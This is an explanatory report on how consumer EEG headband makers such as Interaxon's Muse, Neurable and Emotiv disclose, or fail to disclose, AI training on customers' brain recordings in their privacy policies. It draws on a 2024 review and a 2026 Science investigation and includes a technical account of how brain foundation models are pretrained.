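# How consumer EEG companies disclose AI training on brain data in their privacy policies

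## What consumer EEG devices record and why companies train AI on it

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp or in the ear. For most of its century of use, it was confined to hospitals and laboratories, but companies now sell EEG headbands, headsets, earbuds and headphones to the public without a prescription, for sleep, meditation, focus or play. Several of these companies also use their customers' recordings to train AI models. A company's privacy policy publicly states what data it collects, for what purposes, and who receives it. A year-long investigation by the magazine *Science*, with the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network, found that some of the companies had not at first explicitly disclosed the AI training in their policies, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train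 AI models* (2026).

The consumer neurotechnology market is young. The *Neurotech consumer market atlas*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), counts 271 companies worldwide that work only on neurotechnology. Of these, 153 sell outside medicine, including 52 that make wellness and fitness products. Nearly 64% of the consumer firms rely on EEG. The count excludes companies that mainly do other business, such as Apple, which patented EEG-sensing AirPods in 2023, according to *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026). Market value forecasts tend to cover more than EEG devices. For example, the Chinese-language news report *同意看睡眠報告不等於授權腦波 穿戴裝置蒐集數千萬小時隱私訓練AI* (許, 2026) gives a forecast of $33 billion by 2034 for neurotechnology as a whole.

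### From the electrode to the company's server

An electrode on the skin measures the voltage between its location and a reference point elsewhere on the head, usually some millionths of a volt. Large groups of brain cells acting in step produce this voltage, and the skull weakens and blurs it. Each electrode's signal is recorded as a wavy line, called a channel, which contains no words or pictures.

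Hospital recordings often have around 20 channels. The Muse headband, which the Toronto company Interaxon sells for sleep and meditation, has four electrodes, according to ScienceBlog's *Mind reader*. A pair of headphones from Neurable has 12 sensors and reports focus and fatigue, White wrote in *Brain-sensing headphones know when your focus starts to drift* (2026). Earbuds put their electrodes in the ear. All of these are easier to wear than a hospital cap, but their signal is worse as a result. Hanley and colleagues note that a clenched jaw, a moving face or a lock of hair under a sensor can disturb the recording.

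During the night, the headband turns each voltage into a number many times a second and sends the numbers wirelessly to a phone. An app on the phone can display and store them, and upload them to the company's servers. CFG describes this combination of wearable, phone app and cloud analysis as the infrastructure on which the consumer market runs. Where each step happens depends on the product and matters for privacy. The recording can stay on the phone if the phone computes the score, but the company must receive the recording before a server can compute it.

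To make a sleep report, software filters out slow drift and interference from mains electricity, then divides the night's recording into 30-second windows. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) labels each window as awake, one of three depths of non-REM sleep, or REM sleep. The app adds up these labels, which are estimates, to get totals such as minutes of deep sleep. *REVE* (El Ouahidi, Lys and colleagues, 2025) compared research models on a public set of sleep recordings, and the two best labeled between 78% and 79% of windows correctly, averaged over the five stages. In a June 2025 press release, Muse claimed that its headband was as accurate as expert human scorers.

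Focus scores have no standard equivalent to the five stages used in sleep clinics. A company typically measures the strength or speed of certain rhythms in the signal and places the result on a scale it has chosen. Muse's product page pictures a phone screen that shows "Alpha Peak 12Hz" and labels cognitive performance "Optimal". The alpha peak is a property of the signal, the frequency at which a rhythm of roughly 8 to 12 cycles a second is strongest, but "Optimal" is a judgment about the wearer. A focus score is an inference whichever sensor is used. Muse argues elsewhere that EEG measures what the brain is doing directly, while rings and wristbands only infer it from heartbeat and movement, but this is true of the voltage and not of a focus score.

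A company can therefore hold three quite different sorts of data on one customer:

- Account data: name, email address, payment details, the serial number of the device.
- Raw recordings: the voltage readings themselves, with the time of each.
- Inferred data: the conclusions software draws from the recordings, such as a sleep stage or a focus score.

"Brain data" covers both the recordings and anything software computes from them. Laws often call it neural data. A company that deletes account data, such as names and email addresses, still has the recordings. Researchers have identified individuals from EEG recordings, as Bradbury noted in *Muse sleep band users weren't told their brain data was training AI* (2026).

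Raw recordings, which companies use to train AI, also differ from scores in that a company can analyse them again with new software and draw new conclusions. For example, the archive used to train Muse's AI model includes meditation sessions, and Muse lists among the model's uses grouping people by neural patterns "that may reflect cognitive resilience or early decline".

### Training a brain foundation model

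Until recently, a developer who wanted software to detect seizures needed recordings in which an expert had labelled every segment "seizure" or "non-seizure", and the resulting model could do only that task. Hanley and colleagues describe neurologists and researchers spending days on recordings to extract seconds or minutes of relevant activity, often with several experts reviewing the same data. A company's archive of customers' overnight recordings was of limited use for this kind of training because no expert had labelled them.

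A brain foundation model is an AI model that developers first train on many people's unlabeled brain recordings and then adapt to particular tasks. El Ouahidi and colleagues built one called REVE at the French engineering school IMT Atlantique and released it in 2025. REVE is a useful example because they published both the model and the method they used to train it.

The training data began as 61,415 hours of EEG from 24,274 people, drawn from 92 datasets that were either public or available on request. All recordings were converted to 200 readings a second, filtered and rescaled so that data from different equipment were comparable. The model trains on ten-second samples. Software divides each channel of a sample into short patches and tags each patch with its time and its electrode's three-dimensional position on the head. These tags let one model use recordings from very different caps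 and headbands.

Next the software hides 55% of the patches, the figure *EEGDash Corpus* (2026) reports for retraining the model from scratch. It hides them in blocks that span neighbouring electrodes and moments, because adjacent stretches of EEG look alike and the model could fill scattered gaps by copying what lies next to them. At 200 readings per second per channel, a four-channel headband records 8,000 readings in ten seconds, and the model would have to supply roughly 4,400 of them.

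One part of the model, the encoder, processes only the visible patches and turns them into lists of numbers that summarise them. Another part, the decoder, uses those summaries to predict the hidden signal. The training program compares the prediction with the real recording and computes an error:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|P_m|}\sum_{i\in P_m}\lVert \hat{P}_i-P_i\rVert_1$$

Here $P_m$ is the set of hidden patches, $P_i$ is the true signal in one of them and $\hat{P}_i$ is the model's prediction. The error is the sum of the absolute differences in each patch, averaged over the hidden patches. El Ouahidi and colleagues used absolute rather than squared differences because EEG is noisy, and squaring would let a few extreme readings dominate. The program then adjusts the model's internal values slightly to reduce the error and moves on to the next sample. The model can predict the hidden patches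 only as those values come to capture regularities in the signal, such as how a rhythm continues over time or how activity at one electrode relates to activity at another. El Ouahidi and colleagues also added a second, similar task that requires the model to compress a whole sample into one summary.

After this first phase, called pretraining, developers discard the decoder and adapt the encoder to a specific task. For sleep staging, they attach a small classifier and train it on overnight recordings that experts have labelled. At first they train only the classifier, then they train the encoder too. The labelled dataset can be far smaller than the pretraining dataset, and developers can reuse the same encoder for seizures, stress or emotion.

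Pretraining improves accuracy more for some models than for others. In a test of identifying which of four movements a person was making or imagining, REVE scored 54% without pretraining and 65% with it; guessing would give 25%. A rival model, CBraMod, gained only about two points from its own pretraining. The method is also still changing. *EEG-JEPA* (2026) trains a model to predict its own internal summaries instead of raw waveforms, much of which is noise. With the same core design, data and training time, this raised the average score over 14 tasks from 40.5% to 50.4%.

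*EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found weaker support for this approach. It reviewed 55 EEG foundation models and tested 12 of them on 13 datasets. Specialist models, trained from scratch for one task, remained competitive on many of the tasks, and larger foundation models did not reliably outperform smaller ones. El Ouahidi and colleagues, however, did find that performance improved with size within their own family of models. It is therefore unclear whether a company needs a very large EEG model to write a good sleep report, though the next figures suggest that trying to build one is easier to justify.

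### What customers' recordings are worth

Interaxon trained its brain foundation model on about 50,000 hours of Muse users' recordings, according to Bradbury. That is 6,250 nights of eight hours, or some 17 years of one person's sleep. With four channels and 256 readings a second, it comes to

$$50{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 256 \times 4 \approx 184 \text{ billion readings.}$$

A single night of EEG sampled at 256 Hz contains about 29 million readings. That rate is an assumption, taken from several of the public datasets on which El Ouahidi and colleagues tested REVE, and the total changes in proportion to it.

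Fifty thousand hours is a lot of data by the field's standards. It is more than the 40,907 hours used to train BrainWave, a large model from Zhejiang University, and not far below REVE's total. Two research models from Emotiv, another maker of consumer headsets, each used little more than 1,000 hours, according to figures Liu and colleagues collected.

The 50,000 hours are also a small part of Interaxon's data. In 2025, Muse put its archive at over 1 billion minutes from more than 16 million sessions. A billion minutes is about 16.7 million hours, so 50,000 hours is 0.3% of the archive, which is some 270 times the size of the REVE collection. Earlier, when the company unveiled its Muse S Athena headband, GamesBeat reported that the model had been trained on over 80,000 sessions, or about 0.5% of the 16 million. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Science* investigation, reports that consumer companies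 across the industry have accumulated tens of millions of hours.

Nobody outside these companies can easily assemble a similar collection of recordings. Chatbot developers could gather text from the public internet, but Hanley and colleagues observe that there is no equivalent source of brain recordings. Researchers instead rely on a few public archives, above all the one at Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia, which has recordings from over 14,000 patients. To make new recordings, they have to recruit people, design a task and control the surroundings. Many hospitals lack the means to run even routine EEGs, as Dina reported in *Only 27% of US hospitals can run an EEG. Epitel raised $26m* (2026).

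Having experts read the recordings costs still more. Cleveland Clinic's *Harnessing AI to Bring Real-Time EEG Interpretation to the ICU* (2026) estimates that a technologist may need up to two hours for a 24-hour recording, and a physician another 15 minutes. At that pace, 50,000 hours of recordings would take nearly 4,700 hours of skilled work, which pretraining does not require. A company that already has the recordings has paid the main expense of pretraining, because the computing is cheap by AI standards. Liu and colleagues list REVE's training at 260 hours on a single A100, a processor common in data centres.

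Customers' recordings are also useful for training because they resemble the ones the product will have to interpret. A model trained mostly on 20-channel hospital recordings may do poorly on recordings made with four electrodes in a bedroom, since EEG changes with the equipment, electrode placement and the wearer's state. Designs like REVE's, which accept any arrangement of electrodes, reduce this problem but don't make a bedroom recording as clean as a clinical one.

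Companies also have a commercial reason to train AI on EEG recordings. Hanley and colleagues argue that a company selling a sleep headband can use one pretrained model to develop features for mood, meditation or concentration at a fraction of the former cost. Muse made a similar case, saying it could enter cognitive decline, mental health and digital therapeutics "without costly new datasets". One use of customers' recordings is therefore to help the company develop products those customers did not buy.

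AI trained on EEG could bring considerable medical benefits. The most concrete example so far is a system from Piramidal, an AI startup, and the Cleveland Clinic. It monitors the EEG of intensive care patients, who can have seizures with no outward sign and whose recordings staff typically review only every hour or two. 許 reports that the partners used over 4 million hours of EEG and that the system recognised 90% of seizures in early research. The clinic confirms the 90% figure, reporting that in a pilot on past recordings the software found nine of ten seizures and that nine of ten events it flagged were real. (The clinic calls the second figure specificity, but specificity is the share of seizure-free stretches that the software correctly leaves unflagged.) The system was still being validated for other abnormal patterns in April 2026. The clinic projected that it would cut a review that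 takes two to three hours to 10 or 15 minutes.

The figure of 4 million hours is harder to confirm. The clinic's own account gives no total, and the American Hospital Association's *4 Takeaways on Cleveland Clinic's New AI Co-Pilot for Brain ICU Care* puts it at nearly a million. Both institutions say the data came from public datasets and the clinic's own patients, and the association also mentions other, unnamed partners. Three senior EEG readers and three physicians labelled thousands of hours of the clinic's recordings before the pilot. Those recordings are very different from an unlabelled headband archive, so the pilot is much better evidence for training on hospital EEG than for training on customers' sleep data.

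## What the review of 57 companies counted

For a year-long investigation published in *Science* in November 2026, reporters reviewed 57 companies that collect brain data. The Pulitzer Center, which gives grants to journalists, has a project page titled *The Global Harvesting of Brain Data*. It compares brain recordings with the location, browsing, heart-rate and DNA data that technology companies already collect.

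The published accounts name very few of the 57 companies. All the accounts discuss Interaxon, the maker of Muse. 許 also names Emotiv, and mentions Piramidal as an example of medical research, not as a company under review. None of the accounts gives the full list, so readers can't look up whether the reporters checked a particular headband's maker, or tell how many of the 57 sell to the public or use EEG.

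Bradbury reports that six of the companies (11%) explicitly said they would not sell users' brain data. More than two-thirds allow the data to pass to a new owner if another company acquires them. Eleven (19%) had a privacy policy only for website visitors, and four (7%) had no policy at all. Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) gives the same figures. In total, 15 of the 57 companies (26%) therefore had no privacy policy that applied to the brain data their products collect.

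Neither account gives the exact number behind "more than two-thirds". Two-thirds of 57 is 38, so the phrase means at least 39 companies if it refers to all 57. But only 42 companies had a policy that covered more than website visitors, so at least 39 of those 42, or 93%, would have to permit a transfer. That could well be right, because companies tend to copy this clause from one another almost word for word. The reporters may instead have counted transfer clauses in website-only policies or calculated the share from a smaller total.

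The published counts leave out AI training, the practice at the centre of the investigation. Tom's Hardware writes that "several" companies had not at first disclosed it, while 許 writes that most had not. Neither gives a number. The 26% is not the share of companies that train AI on customers' recordings without telling them, because a company with no policy may not train any models, and Interaxon had a detailed policy when it trained a model.

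### The 2024 baseline

An earlier review is much easier to examine because it describes its method and names every company. *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024) examined 30 companies, including Interaxon, Emotiv and Neurable. The Neurorights Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for legal protection of brain data, released it in April 2024 and describes it as the first report on the data practices of consumer neurotechnology products.

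The review covered companies found through an internet search for products that collected neural data and that consumers could buy or pre-order. It excluded medical devices, products sold only to businesses, and devices that stimulate the brain without measuring it. The 30 companies were all that the search found, so the review was close to a census of the market defined by those criteria. In an interview that month, Science Friday's *New Products Collect Data From Your Brain. Where Does It Go?* (2024), Genser said about 30 such products were on sale.

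Twenty-seven of the companies sold EEG products, priced from $30 for a simple accessory to $25,000 for a research headset. Bía and Mendi used light instead of electrodes. For Flow Neuroscience, the product table lists only a stimulation technique, which seems to conflict with the selection rule.

The researchers gathered each company's privacy policy, along with any terms of service, terms of sale or licence agreement that covered the product. They drew up a code book, a fixed list of questions such as whether the company lets consumers delete their data. Two researchers separately answered the questions for every document, typically with "yes", "no" or "unclear", and copied the wording that supported each answer. When they disagreed, they consulted a third. Starting in August 2023, the team also wrote to all 30 companies, up to three times each, asking for anything missing from their websites.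 Eleven replied, but none sent another policy.

People most often quote the finding that 29 of the 30 companies appeared to have access to users' neural data, with no meaningful limits. This count depends heavily on the researchers' presumption that a company had access if its documents did not address the question. They learned of the one exception only by email, when g.tec, which makes the Unicorn headset, told them that recordings go to the customer's own computer, where the company can't reach them. Emotiv and Mendi described some limits on which staff could see the data, but the researchers gave these little weight because each company set the terms itself.

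BrainCo's FocusCalm headband is harder to place among the 29. According to the policy that Genser and colleagues quote, all EEG data stays in the app on the user's device, and the app purges it after each use. They take this to mean that the data never reaches the cloud. A company that never receives a recording does not have unlimited access to it, so 28 may be a fairer count, at least going by the policy's wording.

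Of the 30 companies Genser and colleagues reviewed, 13 mentioned brain data in at least one document, nine had policies that covered the product but not its neural data, and eight had policies that covered only their websites. The last two groups, 17 companies or 57%, gave customers no specific information about the data their products are designed to collect. (Genser and colleagues put this at 60% in places, apparently because their summary lists eight of 30 as 30%.) The nine companies whose product policies left out neural data are a reason to treat the 26% in the 2026 review as a minimum, because some of the other 42 companies in that review may also have policies that cover a headset without mentioning what it records. The published counts don't separate them out.

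Twenty companies stated that they could share personal information with third parties in some circumstances, most often with service providers, and one stated that it could not. Nine were unclear, eight of them because their policies covered only the website. Genser and colleagues add the nine to the 20 and conclude that 29 of the 30 can share data, but only the 20 said so. Those 20 were describing "personal information", and many of the companies did not make clear whether that term included brain recordings.

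Sixteen companies told users they could withdraw consent to data processing, and 14 said users could have their data deleted. Twelve companies offered both rights, and another 12 mentioned neither. Several offered these rights only where the law requires them, such as in the European Union or California. On security, 17 companies mentioned de-identifying data, six mentioned encryption, and five promised to tell customers about a breach. Only three companies made all three security commitments.

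Genser and colleagues compared these terms with six sets of data protection rules and guidelines, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's consumer privacy law. They did not argue that companies that fell short had broken the law. They are not neutral observers, because their foundation lobbied for the Colorado law that extended privacy protection to neural data.

This matters more for some of the technical statements around the counts than for the counts themselves, which readers can check against the quoted wording. Genser told Science Friday that each device downloads "gigabytes to terabytes" from each user. A headband records roughly 29 million readings in one night, which take up less than 120 megabytes at four bytes each. At that rate, its recordings would pass a gigabyte in nine nights but need some 23 years of nightly use to reach a terabyte.

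### Comparing 2024 with 2026

Four of the published 2026 counts and the combined figure for companies with no applicable policy have rough equivalents in the 2024 review.

| | 2024 review, 30 companies | 2026 review, 57 companies |
|---|---|---|
| States that it will not sell data | 4 (13%) | 6 (11%) |
| May pass data to a new owner | 12 (40%) | More than two-thirds |
| Has a policy for website visitors only | 8 (27%) | 11 (19%) |
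| Has no privacy policy | 0 | 4 (7%) |
| Has no policy that covers the product | 8 (27%) | 15 (26%) |

The transfer figures differ sharply, but the table can't show whether companies became much more willing to hand brain data to a buyer, because it is unclear from the accounts how many of the 30 companies were also among the 57.

Whether any of the original 30 companies added a transfer clause can't be determined from the published figures, because the answer depends on which of them were among the 57. If all 30 were included, some must have added the clause. Only 12 of them allowed a transfer in 2024, so without any changes all 27 newcomers would have to allow one for the total to reach 39, and at least four of those newcomers would have no policy at all. If only ten of the 30 were included, and all ten already had the clause in 2024, then 29 of the 47 newcomers could make up the rest of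 the total without any company changing its policy.

The two reviews may also have used different criteria. Genser and colleagues counted companies that reserve the right to transfer customers' data in a merger or sale, whether or not they mention recordings. Bradbury describes the 2026 figure as a count of companies that allow *brain data* to pass to a new owner. If the reporters included general clauses about personal information, the criteria are similar. If they counted only clauses that mention brain data, the 2026 criterion was stricter, and the difference between the groups is larger than the figures suggest.

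Other differences in the table are too small to mean much. With 30 companies, each company accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so the fall in promises not to sell, from 13% to 11%, amounts to less than one company. The near-identical figures in the bottom row are also weak evidence that nothing has changed, since they may describe largely different companies.

The 2024 researchers included every company that met their criteria, but the accounts of the 2026 investigation don't describe how the reporters chose their 57, so it is unclear what population those companies represent. The Centre for Future Generations counts 153 neurotechnology firms that sell outside medicine. If the reporters looked mainly for companies with large archives of recordings, or for those developing AI, their percentages would not apply to the rest of the market.

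Measuring a trend requires reading the same companies' policies twice and applying the same rules both times. The available accounts allow that comparison for only two companies, Interaxon and Emotiv, and both revised their policies on AI training after questions about it from the *Science* investigation. Their revisions are poor evidence of what the other 28 did, because most companies never had a reporter ask about a particular sentence in their policies.

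### What policy wording reveals about practice

Genser and colleagues draw conclusions only about the content of the documents, not about what companies intend. This limit is sensible because an omission can mislead in either direction. Under the 2024 rules, a reader of g.tec's documents would have presumed that the company had access to Unicorn recordings, which it did not. Interaxon's policy did not mention AI training before the investigation, although the company had trained a model on customers' recordings. In both cases, the facts came from asking the company.

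The same problem affects the figures on selling data. In 2024, two companies implied that they sold data, four stated that they did not, and 24 did not mention the subject. Genser and colleagues combine the two with the 24 to conclude that more than 85% can apparently sell consumer data under certain circumstances. The 24 companies had not ruled out selling data, but their policies don't establish that any of them had sold a recording, or even that it would be lawful to do so. Similarly, the 51 companies in the 2026 review that did not rule out selling cannot be assumed to sell data. Up to 15 of them had no policy in which a customer would expect to find such a promise.

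A company can also make promises outside its privacy policy. In 2024, Neurable told visitors to its homepage that their data would never be sold, and it described its security in more detail there than in its privacy policy. Counting only policies could miss a commitment like this, although a company may find it easier to withdraw a sentence from its homepage. Laws and companies also define "selling" differently, so two companies that make the same promise may be ruling out different things.

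These distinctions tend to disappear when other writers repeat the findings. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, a reprint of a November 2025 *Nature* article, says the 2024 review showed that nearly all the companies had "complete control" over users' data and that most could use it as they pleased. The review found that the companies appeared to have access to the data, and four of them had promised not to sell it. Similarly, a social media post that 許 reproduces cites the 2026 figures as showing that more than two-thirds of companies pass brain data to a new owner when acquired, but the finding was that they allow it.

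The count of missing policies is more reliable, because the missing document is itself the finding. If a company publishes nothing about the data from its headset, a shopper can't learn from its policy what will happen to a recording, whatever the company does in practice. The count could still be wrong, because a company may show customers another policy when they set up the app, after they have paid. Genser and colleagues chose to count only what a shopper could read on the website before buying, and 19 of the 30 companies never answered their request for other documents. It is unclear from the accounts of the 2026 review whether the reporters looked inside the apps.

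Counting by company also hides differences between products. NeuroSky sold many products, but only one app used with its headset had a relevant policy. Genser and colleagues still put NeuroSky among the 22 companies whose policies covered their products, and explained the difficulty in a footnote. The counts don't reflect how many people each policy affects, either. In 2024, Muse reported over 200,000 users and Neuphony, an Indian headband maker, reported just over 200 individual users, but each counted as one company out of 30.

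Any such count starts to go out of date once the policies have been read. The 2024 team began contacting companies eight months before it published, and the *Science* investigation took a year, during which policies could change. Customers may not notice these changes. Only ten of the 30 companies in 2024 committed to telling users about a new policy in a way likely to reach them, such as by email or in-app message. Most of the others only posted the new version on their websites, and BrainAccess, which sells EEG headwear, told users that they were responsible for checking for updates.

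## When a privacy policy discloses AI training

A company discloses a purpose by telling customers which data it will use and why, before it uses the data for that purpose. Genser and colleagues treat this as part of a notice-and-consent model, in which the company first explains its practices and the customer then decides whether to accept them. By that standard, a policy discloses AI training if a careful reader could learn from it that the company will train models on headset recordings.

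To disclose AI training, a policy has to identify both the data and the activity, and companies can be vague about either. Consumer contracts rarely use the term "neural data", according to *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm DWT. Companies instead refer to EEG, sensor, brainwave or biometric data, and many refer only to personal information. A customer who searches a policy for "neural" may therefore find nothing, even if the policy covers EEG recordings. Policies also range from not mentioning training to stating plainly that the company trains models on recordings.

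### From silence to an explicit statement

Some companies have no privacy policy to examine. Others have only what Genser and colleagues call a "web-only" policy, a term they took from a survey of genetic-testing companies by Christopher Slobogin and James Hazel. Web-only policies cover matters such as cookies, IP addresses and payment cards. They can be long, so a shopper may not notice that they don't cover the headset.

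Readers can check whether a privacy policy covers brain recordings in its sentence on scope, usually near the top. Neurable's *Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated October 28, begins with the personal information of "consumer users of this website". Neurable has a separate policy for its app and headphones. If a company's only policy had that website scope, its customers would learn nothing from it about their recordings.

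Many companies whose policies cover the product describe their use of data in general terms. Neurable's *Privacy Policy* (2024), which covers its app and headphones, allows the company to use personal information to "improve the Services" and "develop new products and services". The policy defines personal information to include brainwave data, so these phrases cover EEG recordings. But the only example Neurable gives is Google Analytics, which shows the company which features people use most. A customer would more likely think of app usage statistics than of a model trained on EEG.

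Some purpose clauses are narrower. In the October 2025 version of its policy, Healium, which makes an app that works with EEG headsets, says it processes data so that customers can "make use of our application". Training a model for other products would be hard to fit under that purpose. But the policy also has a separate section on the use of data after processing, so reading the purpose clause alone isn't enough.

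A privacy policy is more informative about AI training when it mentions research or algorithms. Neurosity's *Privacy Policy* (2019) lists "brain/body scientific research" among the uses of data from its Notion headset. In *How we keep your data safe* (Shure, 2025), the EEG earbud company NextSense says it uses data to "optimize sleep and focus algorithms", among other purposes. NextSense's wording is closer to disclosing training, because engineers often optimize an algorithm by training it on recordings, though they can also adjust its settings by hand. Neurosity's "research" could mean publishing a sleep study or building a commercial model.

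Neurable's website policy contains the most explicit statement about AI training among these companies. It describes removing identifiers from a customer's data and then combining it with other users' data "to train and improve our models". Oddly, this sentence appears under the heading "No re-identification", as part of a promise not to trace data back to individuals. The policy's list of uses of personal information does not include training. Neurable updated the policy 11 days before early social media posts about the investigation, but the date alone doesn't show whether the sentence was new or whether reporters had asked about it.

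Readers can also mistake statements about the use of machine learning for disclosures of training. Neurosity defines "Processed Data" as data such as "calm, thought patterns from machine learning". Neurable warns in its *Terms of Service* (2026) that insights in its app may come from machine-learning or AI models. Both statements describe a model interpreting customers' recordings, which is different from training a model on them. Searching for the word "training" can also mislead, because Neurosity uses it for a mental exercise that customers do with the headset and for reviewing customer service calls.

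### How Interaxon's policy changed

In the version of Interaxon's old privacy policy that Genser and colleagues read for their 2024 review, "sensor data" included brainwave patterns along with heartbeat, movement and temperature readings. But the policy did not explicitly tell Muse users that Interaxon trained a brain foundation model on about 50,000 hours of their recordings, after removing names and email addresses.

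Bradbury writes that the company used the data without explicitly telling users, and 許 writes that the policy did not clearly inform them. Under either description, the old policy could still have included a general phrase about research or improvement.

Neurosity's policy defines personal information and sensor data in almost the same words as Muse's old policy did. It also refers to "Meditation Data", although Neurosity describes its app as a tool for emotion tracking and motor imagery. The two companies probably drew on a shared template, or one adapted the other's text. If so, Muse's old policy may also have had a purpose clause, with purposes similar to Neurosity's "brain/body scientific research" and "product enhancement". But matching definitions are only weak evidence of this.

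Interaxon had discussed the training publicly. In a June 2025 press release, Muse announced its "Foundational Brain Model" and credited the company's large archive of recordings. Interaxon staff also prepared a talk for researchers about large-scale self-supervised learning, or training on unlabelled data. In the abstract, which Microsoft hosts, they explain that "widespread consumer adoption" had made it possible to collect neural data extensively.

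A customer who followed the company's news could therefore have learned about the model, but people don't normally look for press releases when they set up a headband, so the announcement is a poor substitute for a sentence in the policy. It is also hard to argue that Interaxon left training out of its policy to protect a trade secret, because it was already promoting the model to people who would see a large archive as a strength.

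Interaxon changed its policy only after reporters from *Science* questioned the company. Nadia Kumentas, its chief marketing officer, replied, "We agree users should be explicitly informed", according to Tom's Hardware. The year-long investigation was published in November 2026, so the reporters probably asked their questions at least five months after the press release. During that time, the company advertised the model while its policy didn't explicitly mention the training.

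In the statement, Kumentas accepts a standard for what users should know, but doesn't concede that the old wording prohibited training or that the training was unlawful. Whether a company may lawfully add a purpose to its policy after using the data for that purpose is a separate question.

Published accounts differ slightly on the new wording. According to Bradbury, the revised policy states that de-identified data *is* used to train machine learning models, while Tech Times UK reports that it *could be* used. Interaxon had already trained a model, so "is" would be more accurate because it describes an existing practice. "Could be" would leave customers unsure whether training had started.

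With either verb, the revised policy explicitly names the activity, which the old policy did not. But according to the two accounts, the new sentence refers only to "machine learning models", which could mean a small classifier that labels sleep stages or a foundation model that Interaxon hopes to use in products for cognitive decline and mental health. A customer who is happy to help with sleep staging might feel differently about the foundation model.

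The revision also came too late for the people whose recordings were among the 50,000 hours, and they may not have heard about it even afterwards. In the version of the policy that Genser and colleagues read, Muse promised to post changes on its website but said only that it might also send an email, depending on the circumstances.

### Whether "improving our services" already covers training

A company with a general phrase in its policy could answer that it had disclosed AI training all along. The argument has five premises:

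1. The policy states that the company uses customers' data to improve its services.
2. That data includes their EEG recordings.
3. The services include the software that turns recordings into sleep stages and scores.
4. Training a model on recordings is an ordinary way to improve that software.
5. A company that discloses a purpose does not also have to list the ordinary means of achieving it.

If all five are true, the policy already discloses model training.

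Whether "data" includes recordings depends on each company's definitions. Neurable counts brainwave data as personal information. Emotiv's policy, effective July 3, 2025, classes EEG data as non-personal but separately allows the company to use it to improve its services (Emotiv, 2025). Both companies' terms on data use therefore cover recordings. The argument is much weaker for the nine companies in the 2024 review whose policies covered a product without mentioning brain data, because their customers couldn't tell whether the general phrase applied to recordings.

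It is hard to dispute that the software is part of the service, or that training is an ordinary way to improve it. For example, engineers can do little to make a sleep-stage classifier more accurate without recordings to train it on.

Most of the disagreement is about whether a company has to name the techniques it uses to process data. One can reasonably argue that it does not, because nobody expects a privacy policy to name the company's database software or statistical tests, and a policy that listed every technique would be longer, harder to read and soon out of date.

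A database that stores last night's recording for the app to display serves only that purpose, but a model trained on the recording can outlast the improvement that justified it, perform tasks unrelated to the original product, and become something the company sells. Customers may care about those possibilities even if they have no opinion about databases. Companies can disclose training in one sentence, as Interaxon and Neurable have done.

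The argument also fails to distinguish permission from disclosure. A phrase may be broad enough to permit a use without giving customers any idea that it will happen. How well "improving our services" discloses AI training depends on what the company trains and why, as three cases show.

Suppose a headband often mistakes REM sleep for wakefulness in older customers. Engineers collect recordings from some of those customers, ask experts to label them, retrain the classifier and send the new version to everyone's app. The argument works here because the company uses the recordings to repair the feature that customers bought, and the people who supplied them get better reports. Those people might still be surprised that an expert reviewed their night's recording in 30-second windows.

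Training a general foundation model is closer to what Interaxon did. Such a model might improve the sleep report, although a specialist model might do that just as well. The company can also adapt a foundation model for products that do not yet exist.

The exact wording affects which uses a policy covers. Emotiv defines its services as those "we provide to you", which fits a more accurate focus score much better than a future dementia test for somebody else. Neurable's phrase about developing new products is broader and would probably permit training a general model, but a customer would have to guess that developing a product involves training AI on their brain recordings.

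In a hypothetical case, a drug company might pay to license the model for a clinical trial, for example to measure how a sleeping pill affects deep sleep. This would not count as improving the services, because the customers' headbands would work exactly as they did before. The licence fees might help pay for better headbands, but if that were enough, any profitable use of the data would count as improving the services, and the phrase would rule out nothing.

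A company that wants to license its model can use much broader language. Neurable's 2024 policy lets the company use de-identified data, and share it with third parties, "for our lawful business purposes", and improving the services is only one of the examples listed. That wording would probably permit the licence, but customers learn even less about AI training from it than from "improve the Services".

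Neurable promises to ask for consent before using personal information for a new purpose that is incompatible with the original one. The promise may not help in the drug company case, because the policy treats de-identified data separately from personal information and because Neurable would decide whether a new use was compatible.

### The purpose clauses of four companies

The policies of Emotiv, Neurable, Neurosity and NextSense differ in age as well as wording. Neurosity's dates from 2019, before brain foundation models became common. Emotiv's 2025 text appears to be the version customers could read before the company revised it after questions from the *Science* investigation.

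| Policy | Stated purposes for brain data | Wording closest to AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Emotiv, July 3, 2025 | Providing and improving the services; research | "scientific and historical research purposes" |
| Neurable app and headphones, August 30, 2024 | Providing, personalizing and improving the services; new products | "develop new products and services" |
| Neurable website, October 28, 2026 | Improving products and services; training models | "train and improve our models" |
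| Neurosity, September 10, 2019 | Feedback and reports; support; research; product enhancement | "brain/body scientific research" |
| NextSense, September 8, 2025 | Providing and improving the services; product and brand development | "optimize sleep and focus algorithms" |

Of the phrases that don't mention training, NextSense's is the most useful to a customer because it identifies the software the company wants to improve and what it does. The phrase would clearly cover fixing a sleep-stage algorithm, but not building a general model for other companies' products. Emotiv's research phrase has no such limit, and "historical research" is an odd purpose for EEG recordings. The wording closely resembles a standard phrase in European data protection law, so it may be weak evidence of Emotiv's actual plans.

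Emotiv's purposes for EEG data are also easy to miss. The policy has a section on how the company uses personal information, but Emotiv does not count EEG data as personal information. It gives the purposes for EEG data in a later section about the steps it takes to protect customers. Neurable similarly mentions training within its promise not to re-identify people. A customer who reads only the section on uses in either policy will miss these disclosures.

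All four companies also list purposes for data that they have de-identified, anonymized or combined with other people's. Neurosity uses such data to improve its products and may provide it to researchers. NextSense uses it for product design and "messaging", which suggests marketing. Because Interaxon and Neurable describe training on de-identified data, these purposes may matter more for AI training than the longer lists for personal information.

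The term "aggregated" is also ambiguous. It can mean a statistic, such as the average amount of deep sleep among customers in their forties, or a collection of individual recordings. Emotiv's policy describes aggregation as combining one customer's EEG data with that of others, which could include compiling a training set. A foundation model can be trained only on the recordings themselves, but a customer who reads that a company uses only "aggregated" data may reasonably assume this means averages.

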